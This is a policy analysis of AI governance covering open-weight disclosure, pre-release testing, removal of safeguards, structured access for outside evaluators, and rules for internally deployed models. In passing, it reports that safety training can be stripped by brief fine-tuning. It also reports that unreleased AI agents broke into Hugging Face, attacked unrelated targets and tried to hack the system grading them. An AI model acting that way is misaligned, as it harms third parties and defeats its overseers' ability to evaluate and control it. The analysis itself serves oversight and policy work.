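Open developers disclose far more than closed developers about basic facts such as size and design, many of which anyone can read from the files. They disclose less about safeguards and monitoring after release. The three influential publishers of weights disclose much less about risks than the closed developers. Because the groups are small, a single company can change the result. Without IBM, the open developers' average for risks would fall from 40% to 25%, below the closed developers' 28%.

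Disclosure of risk tests was poor both among companies that release weights and among those that don't. Only AI21 Labs, IBM, Anthropic and OpenAI tested their models for risks before release and published the results on release, and two of the four release weights. Only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat a risk evaluation. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies advertise their models' abilities because this attracts customers, but say less about risks because doing so could expose them to lawsuits.

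In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the median open developer already scored 5.5 points more than the median closed developer, mainly because it disclosed more about data, labour and other inputs. The two medians were equal for information about how people used the models. The average score for all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in the next edition, and Meta's score roughly halved. But the index kept only 9 of its 100 indicators unchanged and made several of the others stricter, so the fall does not reflect changes in company behaviour alone.

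Outsiders cannot fill every gap in a developer's disclosures by studying the weights. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires.

The index covers only 13 companies, but many people download models from much smaller developers. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They searched each model's "model card", the page where its developer describes it, for keywords in risk categories set out by NIST, the US standards agency. Of the 500 models, 498 (99.6%) had a card, 376 (75.2%) had fields specifically about safety, and 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy.

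Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance keywords a model's card contained. The developer mattered more, with Meta and Google using many of the keywords and Alibaba's Qwen models relatively few. This suggests that users' demand does little to improve documentation. However, the study compared only models that were already among the most popular, so these may still have better cards than obscure ones.

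A keyword count also can't show what a developer wrote in a card about a subject. For example, 256 cards contained words associated with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. One developer might use those words to report a careful test, another to forbid weapons research, and a third to admit that it has tested nothing, yet all three cards would count the same. The count also can't show whether a statement is true, and it omits any test that the developer describes only in a separate technical report.

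Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often contain general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the developer tested the model or when its safeguards failed. Users can therefore learn little about the safety of popular open models even when almost all of them have model cards. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that would state which other models influenced the new one, how its developer trained it to behave safely, and how it performed in tests. Their study did not include hosted models, so it does not show that developers who release weights document their models worse than other developers do.

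### The argument for heavier duties before release

A developer cannot recall published weights, so it has to rely on the precautions it took beforehand. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can help after publication, but only at certain chokepoints.

The most detailed proposal for stricter testing is a framework by Tse and colleagues (November 2026), which Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. It identifies which of the usual steps for managing a powerful model's risks depend on the developer keeping control, such as checking customers' identities.

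The framework asks developers to consider how people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it would let them do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Releasing the weights makes the uses harder to predict and lets more people modify the model. Tse and colleagues therefore want lower evaluation triggers for open models, so that a developer would investigate or restrict a release at a level of ability that might be acceptable in a hosted model.

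Supporters of treating released weights differently also want developers to measure a model's abilities differently when its weights will be released. A host can test a model with its filters and monitoring in place, but a publisher of weights has to estimate the most that a skilled, well-funded group could achieve by training the model further. Ordinary users would not need the same skill, because one group could remove the safeguards and upload the altered model for everyone else.

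Suppose a model solves 10% of the tasks in a hacking test when the host's safeguards are working, and 60% after someone has removed its safety training. If the developer's trigger for stricter measures is 40%, the hosted model falls below it and the released weights exceed it, although the weights are identical. Under the framework, the developer of the open model should also use a trigger lower than 40%, but it does not specify how much lower.

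The developer then places the model in one of three zones. Green means full release with basic documentation, yellow means a restricted or gradual release with added safeguards, and red means suspending the release. Developers should also repeat the affected tests whenever they materially change the model or how they release it. A retesting rule would help close the gap in California's law for hosted models whose weights are released later.

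The framework is voluntary, and each developer decides which zone its model belongs in. Because Z.AI publishes weights, it has a commercial interest in standards that still permit release, but its support for stricter tests is also harder to dismiss as a rival's attack on open models. The framework leaves out the risk of people losing control of AI because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that releasing weights increases it.

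Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) go further in *Beyond the Binary* and argue that a developer should release a model only as openly as its demonstrated safety allows. A duty to test and report would let a developer publish a dangerous model as long as it disclosed the danger honestly. Under their approach, the developer would have to restrict access or keep the weights private. They accept that some future models might never be safe enough to publish.

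Özcan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models from 2025. Anthropic judged that its hosted model Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. They acknowledge that those benchmarks do not measure the weapons risk, so R1 may not have been as dangerous. But each company applied its own standard, and outsiders had no common test for checking either decision.

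### How long safeguards last

The need for stricter tests depends heavily on how easily people can remove a model's safety training. Tse and colleagues report that a few harmful training examples can undo it. Some developers have tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge, but as few as ten further training examples have defeated leading methods. Gomes cites the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found in 2025 that people could remove safeguards within minutes using a few dozen examples. Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident when they train it on harmless data.

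A more promising approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data. Models trained this way resist later tampering much better than models that developers try to fix after training, and they perform just as well on unrelated tasks. But a user can still give such a model the missing information, for instance by connecting it to a search tool.

Most of these experiments date from 2023 to 2025, so newer safeguards may be stronger. But in November 2026, Tse and colleagues still considered durable safeguards an unsolved problem. They also warned that the gap between a model's dangerous abilities with and without safeguards grows with model size, and that tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are. They want developers to state this extra uncertainty when reporting an open model's remaining risk.

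EU law does little about people who remove safeguards. The Commission's guidelines suggest that someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties when the modification uses one third of the computation used to train the original model. Gomes points out that removing safeguards takes negligible computation. If the person who removes them owes nothing under these rules, regulators can only require the original developer to test for tampering, and the test is most useful before release.

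Advocates of open models reply that hosted safeguards fail too. In a 2024 study that Gomes cites, Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo the safety training of its hosted model GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20. This is a good reason to require tampering tests from any developer that sells fine-tuning, whether or not it publishes weights. Hosting is still less risky than releasing weights, because a host can screen customers' training data, test the altered model and withdraw the service. How much less risky depends on how often hosts catch misuse in time, which outsiders have little way of knowing.

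### Measuring the added risk

Advocates also argue that a dangerous ability matters less if people can already get the same help elsewhere. The *marginal risk* of a release is the risk it adds beyond what existing tools make possible. Tse and colleagues accept this principle and propose testing open models according to how they compare with the best closed models. Open models that surpass the best closed models would get the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. Models of equal ability would go through standardized tests, and those well below the best would need only simpler checks.

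Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version of the model for biological and cyber misuse and compared it with existing open and closed models. The altered version performed worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3, but may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open models. OpenAI treated these results as support for releasing gpt-oss.

The added risk depends on the baseline. Suppose novices can complete 20% of the tasks in a hacking test with ordinary search tools, 44% with the best weights already public, and 50% with a new model after someone has removed its safeguards. The new model adds 6 percentage points over the existing weights and 30 over search tools.

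If five developers in a row each add 6 points, together they raise the novices' score from 20% to 50%, yet each can truthfully say that its own release made little difference. Tse and colleagues recognize this problem and advise developers to review the cumulative trend. California's law doesn't count other foundation models as existing sources, so its baseline is closer to the search tools.

Comparing a model's capabilities with those of a hosted model can understate the risk of releasing its weights. If a hosted model could complete 55% of the tasks but its safeguards stopped most novices from using it for hacking, publishing the weights of a slightly weaker model could still add a great deal of risk. A fair comparison would measure what novices can get from the hosted model, including by evading its safeguards.

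The baseline also changes quickly. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the AI Security Institute that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. Mozilla puts the gap at about four months on broader measures. If one developer withholds its weights, another may soon publish an equally capable model. But a few months could still give defenders time to repair vulnerable software. Tests of today's hosted models could also warn them what downloadable models will soon be able to do.

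### What each side would have to show

The two positions can be partly combined because they mostly concern different duties. A legislature could excuse small publishers from describing a model's design while requiring anyone who releases a highly capable model to test a tampered copy before release. The EU already combines its exemption with mandatory evaluations for systemic-risk models. Lawmakers would still disagree about how capable a model has to be before the heavier duties apply and how much testing to require.

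Supporters of lighter duties would have to show that outsiders who examine released weights learn what a safety report would have told them, soon enough to prevent harm. The transparency index measures only what companies disclose, so it doesn't provide this evidence. Supporters would also need evidence that testing or reporting duties discourage developers from publishing weights. Researchers could look for this effect in Europe by comparing releases just above and just below the systemic-risk threshold, before and after the duties began in August 2025. They would have to allow for developers who train smaller models for other reasons.

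Supporters of heavier duties would have to show that tests on tampered models predict what people do with the weights after release, that released models help attackers substantially more than existing tools do, and that bad test results lead developers to delay or change a release. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models by mid-2025, but argue that this does not prove the models safe. Because developers cannot monitor downloaded copies, a lack of reported misuse is weak evidence for either side.

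## The case for structured access with rights for outside examiners

A developer that keeps a dangerous model on its own servers controls both how people use it and who examines it. Supporters of structured access want developers to keep control over use, but many now want outsiders to have a right to examine the model, one the developer cannot easily refuse.

### Shevlane's argument

Shevlane (2022) named the approach in *Structured Access*. Under structured access, a developer controls how people interact with a model so that they cannot use it to do harm, deliberately or by accident. The developer also stops them from getting around these limits by altering the model or building their own version, because safety features achieve little if anyone can remove them.

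A developer can limit how a model is used through the model itself or through the procedure for getting access. If it does not want the model to give medical diagnoses, it could remove medical text from the training data, or vet customers and turn away those who want the model for diagnosis. Vetting works only while the developer keeps the weights, since anyone who has them can pass them on.

Shevlane's main point is that a model's weights are both information, which people can copy and study, and a tool, which people can use. Publishing the weights gives people both, whereas a hosted service lets them use the tool without getting the information. Withholding only part of the information does not work as well. Microsoft researchers worried about offensive answers from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was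 unusable without that code, but people could find a replacement online and then use the model without restriction.

OpenAI's GPT-3 was the early example of structured access. Approved customers sent it requests through a web page or an API. OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. A company could probably get permission to build a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions, but not one that would discuss any topic. If the chatbot later became more general, OpenAI could notice this in the requests and cut off the company's access. Shevlane recommends network services because the operator controls what the program does, and Stallman objects to them for much the same reason.

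OpenAI itself chose the customers, wrote the rules and decided how much of the model researchers could see. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane suggested that companies could let a neutral third party decide which uses to permit, and that governments could require developers of widely used models to let outsiders study them. But these were possible additions to structured access, so a company could fit Shevlane's definition and still turn away every researcher who applied.

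### Research interfaces

An ordinary API returns a model's answers and little else. Researchers may also want its *log-probabilities*, which show how likely the model considered each possible next word, or its *activations*, the internal values it computes while producing an answer. Shevlane described two ways to provide these without releasing the weights. A researcher could send the developer an analysis program, and the developer would run it on the model and return the results. Or the developer could give trusted researchers deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help people rebuild the model.

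Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager developed the idea in a 2023 report on what outside researchers need. According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), Bucknall and Trager proposed a dedicated research API, with independent review of who could use it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites their report among its evidence that existing APIs lack the depth and flexibility that much research requires.

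*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) lists what examiners may need, including activations, fine-tuning, earlier versions of a model, the developer's internal test results, and the "base" model from before later training shaped its behaviour. An API can provide the base model without giving researchers the weights.

A research interface determines what an examiner can see, but it does not oblige the developer to give anyone access. Independent reviewers take that choice away from the developer only if their decisions are binding. Shevlane thought an interface might cost too much for many academic laboratories that build models, and suggested a shared platform that would host many developers' models and apply consistent rules about access.

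### Safe harbours for testers

Many tests need only an ordinary account, but the company can close it or sue the researcher. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended one of the co-authors, an artist who had found that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". These cases come from the researchers' own experience and conversations with colleagues, so they do not show how common suspensions were.

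Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two voluntary commitments. One is a legal safe harbour, under which a company promises not to sue people for good-faith research. Researchers must report flaws promptly, respect other users' privacy and keep details of the flaws confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They don't have to apply in advance, because the protection depends on how they behaved. The company also cannot be the sole judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time.

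The other commitment, a technical safe harbour, protects researchers' accounts. A company could let universities or non-profit organizations approve researchers and hold each organization responsible for misuse of its API keys. Or it could keep making the decisions itself, but give reasons for them and let researchers appeal. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to some research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal.

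These commitments would place little burden on companies because they would not give researchers deeper access. Researchers would see only what the company already offers, could test a model only after its release, and would pay for their own use unless the company gave them credits. A company also cannot protect researchers from prosecution, for instance if a test involves generating illegal images.

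### The EU's code of practice

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, developers are supposed to find examiners themselves. The Code is voluntary, but it gives developers of systemic-risk models a recognized way to comply with the AI Act. The experts who led the Code's drafting said in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they expected the Act's systemic-risk duties to cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

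Companies that sign the Code must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, the access evaluators should get can include activations, log-probabilities, the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. A company does not need outside evaluators if it can show that its model is about as safe as one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

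Measure 3.5 of the Code covers examination after release. Signatories give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including its least restricted version, and publish the criteria for choosing among applicants. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. A developer can provide this access through an API, on its own premises, or by publishing the weights.

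The Code calls for "appropriate" access before release but does not say how much that is. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

- Black-box access with minimal information about the model, which might be enough for a minor update.
- Limited access to the model's internals with substantial information, for a model that is much more capable than its predecessor.
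- White-box access with comprehensive information, for a step change in ability or when the decision to release depends on the results.

Evaluators also need enough time. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some assessments last more than 20 business days, which gives evaluators time to design tests for the particular model and repeat those that go wrong.

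The Code limits a signatory's discretion, but it still lets the signatory choose its evaluators and make the first judgement about what access is appropriate.

### Audits and control over publication

Newer proposals would let outsiders examine the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors assess leading developers' systems and practices against standards and verify their safety claims. Auditors would have "deep, secure access to non-public information", so they could compare a published claim with the internal tests behind it. The proposal focuses on models whose weights are not public.

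The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that a coalition of evaluators, including METR, set out conditions in September 2026 after both companies offered to admit outside assessors. The coalition asked for the same access as a company's internal assessors, contact with its board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation. It also wanted each company to admit several evaluators with different perspectives.

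Anthropic and OpenAI said that evaluators should be free to publish, but both then sought significant control over publication, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). They worried about exposing trade secrets. One Reuters source pointed out that a trade secret can also be evidence about a model's risk.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) includes the companies' replies to Reuters. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reviews and approves reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it removes secret details but does not seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

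METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in shows how much a company can restrict an examiner. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

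Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for keeping some information secret because it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious people. Evaluators can see more than the public and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that this relies too heavily on the evaluators' judgement. There is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so other researchers need the underlying evidence to develop one. Cotra's objection is weaker for subjects with established tests, because readers can more easily judge whether an evaluator's method was sound.

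Legislation could strengthen examiners' position. Goyal and colleagues cite the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 that proposes audit requirements for leading developers. OpenAI supports the bill, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026).

### A licence right and an operator's permission

The AGPL gives users a right to source code that does not depend on the operator's permission. The table compares the AGPL with three arrangements for examining hosted models.

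| Arrangement | Who gets access | To what | Who pays | Who can refuse | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGPL, section 13 | Every network user of a modified program | Source code | Operator | Nobody, lawfully | Everything they receive |
| Legal safe harbour | Anyone who follows the rules | What customers can already use | Researcher, unless given credits | Nobody in advance | Flaws, usually after up to 90 days |
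| EU Code, after release | Evaluators chosen under published criteria | The model, including its least restricted version | Developer | Developer, within the Code's limits | Findings, normally after no more than 30 business days |
| Company invitations in 2026 | Groups the company chooses | Whatever the company agrees to | Varies | Company | Findings, often with redactions |

Suppose a charity suspects that a city's benefits calculator makes mistakes. If the city built the calculator by modifying an AGPL program, anyone at the charity who uses it can obtain the code, study it and publish the errors. They can keep the code even if the city blocks their accounts. If the calculator relies on a hosted AI model, the charity needs the developer's permission to do more than send ordinary requests, and its research may end if it loses its account.

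The AGPL can create this right because the city needs the original author's permission to modify the program. An AI developer that hosts its own model needs no such permission, so examiners would have to get their right from a statute or a legally enforceable promise. An examiner who is refused access knows it and can complain, whereas AGPL users often do not know that an operator owes them code.

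The right to test a model through an ordinary account could be as automatic as the right to source code under the AGPL. A statute could void any term of service that forbids good-faith testing, so every user would have the right without applying. For deeper access, a statute could give anyone who meets published criteria a right to be admitted within a fixed time, and an independent body could decide disputes. Applicants would still have to prove they qualify, but a developer could not reject them for having criticized it.

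The AGPL's model of free access is harder to apply to AI models, because every request uses computing power, whereas an operator can supply source code to another user for almost nothing. Suppose a thorough test takes 500,000 requests at one cent each. Ten teams would cost the developer $50,000, but 10,000 users with the same right would cost it $50 million. A law could give each approved team a fixed free allowance and let everyone else test at the ordinary price.

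Lawmakers could not safely give every user the deepest access. Structured access is meant to keep a version of the model without safeguards from the public. The developer could still monitor how that version is used and shut it down, but by then someone might already have the help they wanted.

AGPL users can also keep the code they receive, while an API examiner can lose access to a model when the developer replaces it. Longpre and colleagues say researchers often need continued access to a version that doesn't change. A statute could require developers to keep retired models available to examiners for a set period, though developers would have to reserve some computing power to run them.

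If a developer has released the weights, examiners already have most of these rights in practice. Longpre and colleagues give this as one reason Meta's Llama models are popular among researchers. An access duty for released weights could therefore be much narrower, mainly covering the developer's internal test results and, if the developer also hosts the model, the filters on its service.

### Power, selection, leakage and cost

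Critics object that structured access concentrates power in the companies that decide who may use a model and for what. Shevlane replies that publishing the weights lets each person use the model freely but gives nobody a say in how others use it. People who already have power may also benefit most from published weights. For example, an employer can use AI to monitor its staff, but an employee cannot use it to monitor the boss.

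Shevlane's reply works better for use than for examination, because critics need nobody's permission to test a downloaded copy.

Giving the decisions to a government also creates a problem of independence. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the US government's AI testing centre, officially an independent division of the Commerce Department, were answering informally to a White House office.

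A developer may also choose examiners who are unlikely to embarrass it. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into the company's access programmes. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), which favours structured access for academics, warns that such access could entrench inequalities between researchers.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot restrain a company that can revoke its authority, and notes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the need for good relations with companies also affected the design of its pilot assessments, which gave companies the option of a "silent exit". Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for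 trusted AI cops* that other critics distrust some evaluators because of their close ties to effective altruism, a charitable movement that treats AI as a major danger.

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. Using several groups with different outlooks, as the evaluators' coalition proposes, would also make any one group's bias matter less. But a company that selects all the groups can still leave out its harshest critics. Longpre and colleagues propose letting universities and non-profits approve researchers, which addresses this problem more directly, provided the company does not choose those organizations too.

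Deeper access also creates a risk of leaks. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design. Evaluators who work for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another. Attackers also target examiners. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credit. It also disclosed that others tried and failed to reach internal data in May. It believes they obtained no sensitive information.

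Examiners can do most of this work while the weights stay on the developer's servers, which makes theft of the whole model less likely. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, records of everything an examiner opens, and supervised rooms for reading documents. METR shares its most sensitive information only with the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by codename. Secure enclaves, a form of protected hardware, could let examiners run tests without exposing the weights, but Charnock and colleagues think such tools need to become more efficient for very large models.

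Some precautions make independent examination harder. Reuters reports that companies have discussed having their employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at another laboratory at the same time. Few people have the necessary expertise, so such a bar could leave some companies without a qualified examiner. The EU's Code exempts a company that cannot find one.

Examination also takes developers' time. Their staff must set up secure access, answer questions and supervise visitors, and a long evaluation can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues recommend designating an employee to deal with evaluators and adopting standard terms, so that each evaluation does not begin with a new negotiation. A legislature could also require the deepest access only for a handful of the most capable models. A small company would then not have to build a research interface. It would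 still have to tolerate good-faith testing by its users, but this requires no new staff.

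## The case for duties that begin before release

AI companies usually use a new model internally before releasing it, sometimes for months. A law that applies only when a model reaches outside users, through an API or a download, does not cover this period, so outside examiners may not know that the model exists and cannot ask to study it. Supporters of earlier duties argue that a model can already do serious harm at this stage, because it may be writing the company's code, running its experiments and helping to train its successor.

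### Models that only staff can use

Companies often give their own staff a less restricted model than the one they sell, which has filters and is trained to refuse harmful requests. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version that tries to do whatever they ask, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026). The company may also let this version read private code, change experimental code and start training runs.

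Outsiders have few ways to learn about a model that a company uses only internally. Once a company sells a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial plans before they begin testing.

Unreleased models have already caused trouble. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks, which a limited number of staff were using. It failed in ways that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before letting some staff use it again. Unreleased models also broke into Hugging Face in 2026, though that company had no part in OpenAI's tests. Amodei notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the AI agents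 attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August to strengthen its safeguards.

The first of these cases also counts against banning internal use until every test is complete. OpenAI found the failures because staff were using the model, so such a ban might have delayed their discovery.

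The time between internal use and release varies. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and cites METR's estimate that in early 2026 companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of public ones. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) says that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

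AI companies may now keep some models for internal use permanently. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

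The sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check what they say about control. The models' abilities are easier to confirm, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic did not dispute the concern about internal use, and a spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

OpenAI manages its models in three stages that a legislature could copy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists them as research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. Researchers keep a new model in an isolated environment. Once staff can use it, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), adds that training takes place offline and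 that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes a still earlier trigger, arguing that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. For now, OpenAI sets these rules for itself and can change them.

### Internal use in state law

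A company can become a frontier developer under California's Senate Bill 53 as soon as it starts training a large enough model, even if it never releases one. The public transparency report is due only on deployment, but large developers have earlier duties. Their published frameworks must explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. These developers must also review their assessments before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

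Suppose a large developer finishes training a model in January, gives it to staff in February and opens an API in August. The public can read the developer's general framework throughout. The state's Office of Emergency Services should receive a summary of any internal-use risk assessment within about three months, unless the developer follows another reasonable schedule. The public doesn't see a report on this particular model until the API opens in August, and would never see one if the API didn't open.

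An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public. Legislators removed this requirement and made the summaries confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis and a speech by the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that CalMatters transcribed. PolicyRisk reports that, within the emergency office, only staff who need the summaries can see them.

The law does not define "extensively". It could refer to the number of employees using the model, the hours it runs or how much the company relies on it. Kwon and Casper also describe a model that a developer assesses in January and then alters daily in February. By March it may be much more capable, but the developer uses its own criteria to decide whether any of the changes requires a new disclosure.

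The state receives a summary without the underlying test data and has no independent way to check it. Even a summary written in good faith will leave out vulnerabilities the developer hasn't found. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) reports that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor and secure Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

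The $500 million revenue threshold is particularly unsuited to internal models, because a company earns nothing from selling access to a model it uses only internally. A laboratory that relies on investors' money could use such a model every day without having to send the state a summary.

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper found nearly the same internal-use provisions in New York's RAISE Act. New York also requires large developers to register with a state office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. Officials therefore know which companies to question, but not which models those companies use internally. California has no register, but it protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and employees may be the only people able to tell officials that a summary is wrong. Kwon and Casper found no such protection in New York's law.

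### Before a model reaches the EU market

The EU's duties for general-purpose models mostly begin when a developer places a model on the market. Pistillo considers it an open question whether a model used only by the developer's staff can count as being on the market.

The EU AI Act's wording gives a developer grounds to argue that its duties for a general-purpose model begin only when it places the model on the market. Article 2 mentions these models only in connection with placing them on the market, and the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point.

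The opposing argument depends on the difference between a model and a system. An AI system combines a model with other parts, such as a coding tool that can open files and run programs. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. According to its introductory text, a developer that builds its own model into such a system should be treated as having placed the model on the market. Staff nearly always use a model through such a system, so most internal models would be covered. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive, and Kwon and Casper also accept it.

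The same passage exempts purely internal processes that do not affect people's rights and are not essential to providing a product or service to others. A model that sorts a company's invoices would probably qualify. One that writes much of the code for the company's next product is harder to classify, because customers will eventually depend on its work.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as one source of such risk. But companies must submit the detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a purely internal model, officials mainly receive the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents, but Maheshwari and colleagues read the Code as requiring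 reports on the risks of internal use. This difference would largely disappear if a court accepted that using a model internally counts as placing it on the market.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights from developers. But its ban on unapproved models would apply only to release outside the company.

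| Rule | Does it apply to a model that only staff use? | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Yes, for large developers | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, for large developers | Similar summaries, and the developer's registration |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Unsettled | At least the signatory's general framework and reports of serious incidents |
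| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Partly, since the ban applies only on release | Code, data and weights, if officials know whom to ask |

### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

During 2026, Dario Amodei's proposals shifted toward oversight that begins earlier. In June, he wanted the government to be able to block or reverse releases of dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, he called for outside evaluators to work inside each leading company with the same kind of access as employees, as government supervisors sometimes do in banks. They would study how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.

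Amodei (2026) outlined a law in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, list its main elements as mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside laboratories, and government power to block training as well as release. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. This rule covers only internal use, so it would apply even if no customer ever had access to the model.

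David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

Fixed costs take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a team of evaluators cost $5 million a year, a developer earning $5 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while one earning $10 million would spend half. This is a strong objection to putting evaluators in every company that trains or adapts a model, but a much weaker one to a duty that covers only the few developers training the most powerful models. Exempting a business that adapts a small model for its own accounts department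 would not weaken that duty.

One reply, reported by VandeHei and Allen, is that small models can be dangerous too, particularly when people can download them and remove their safeguards. But this mainly supports duties on release and gives little reason to inspect a start-up's internal tools.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) distrusts Anthropic for a different reason. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. This is an argument for duties that the companies do not control, whereas Sacks's criticism is an argument for fewer duties. A law could address Karpf's concern by letting officials choose the evaluators, and Sacks's by exempting small developers.

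### The privacy of internal work

The Free Software Foundation rejected Apple's early licences partly because they made people publish changes they had kept to themselves. A developer could likewise object to a duty to report on internal models, because it has not given or offered them to anyone.

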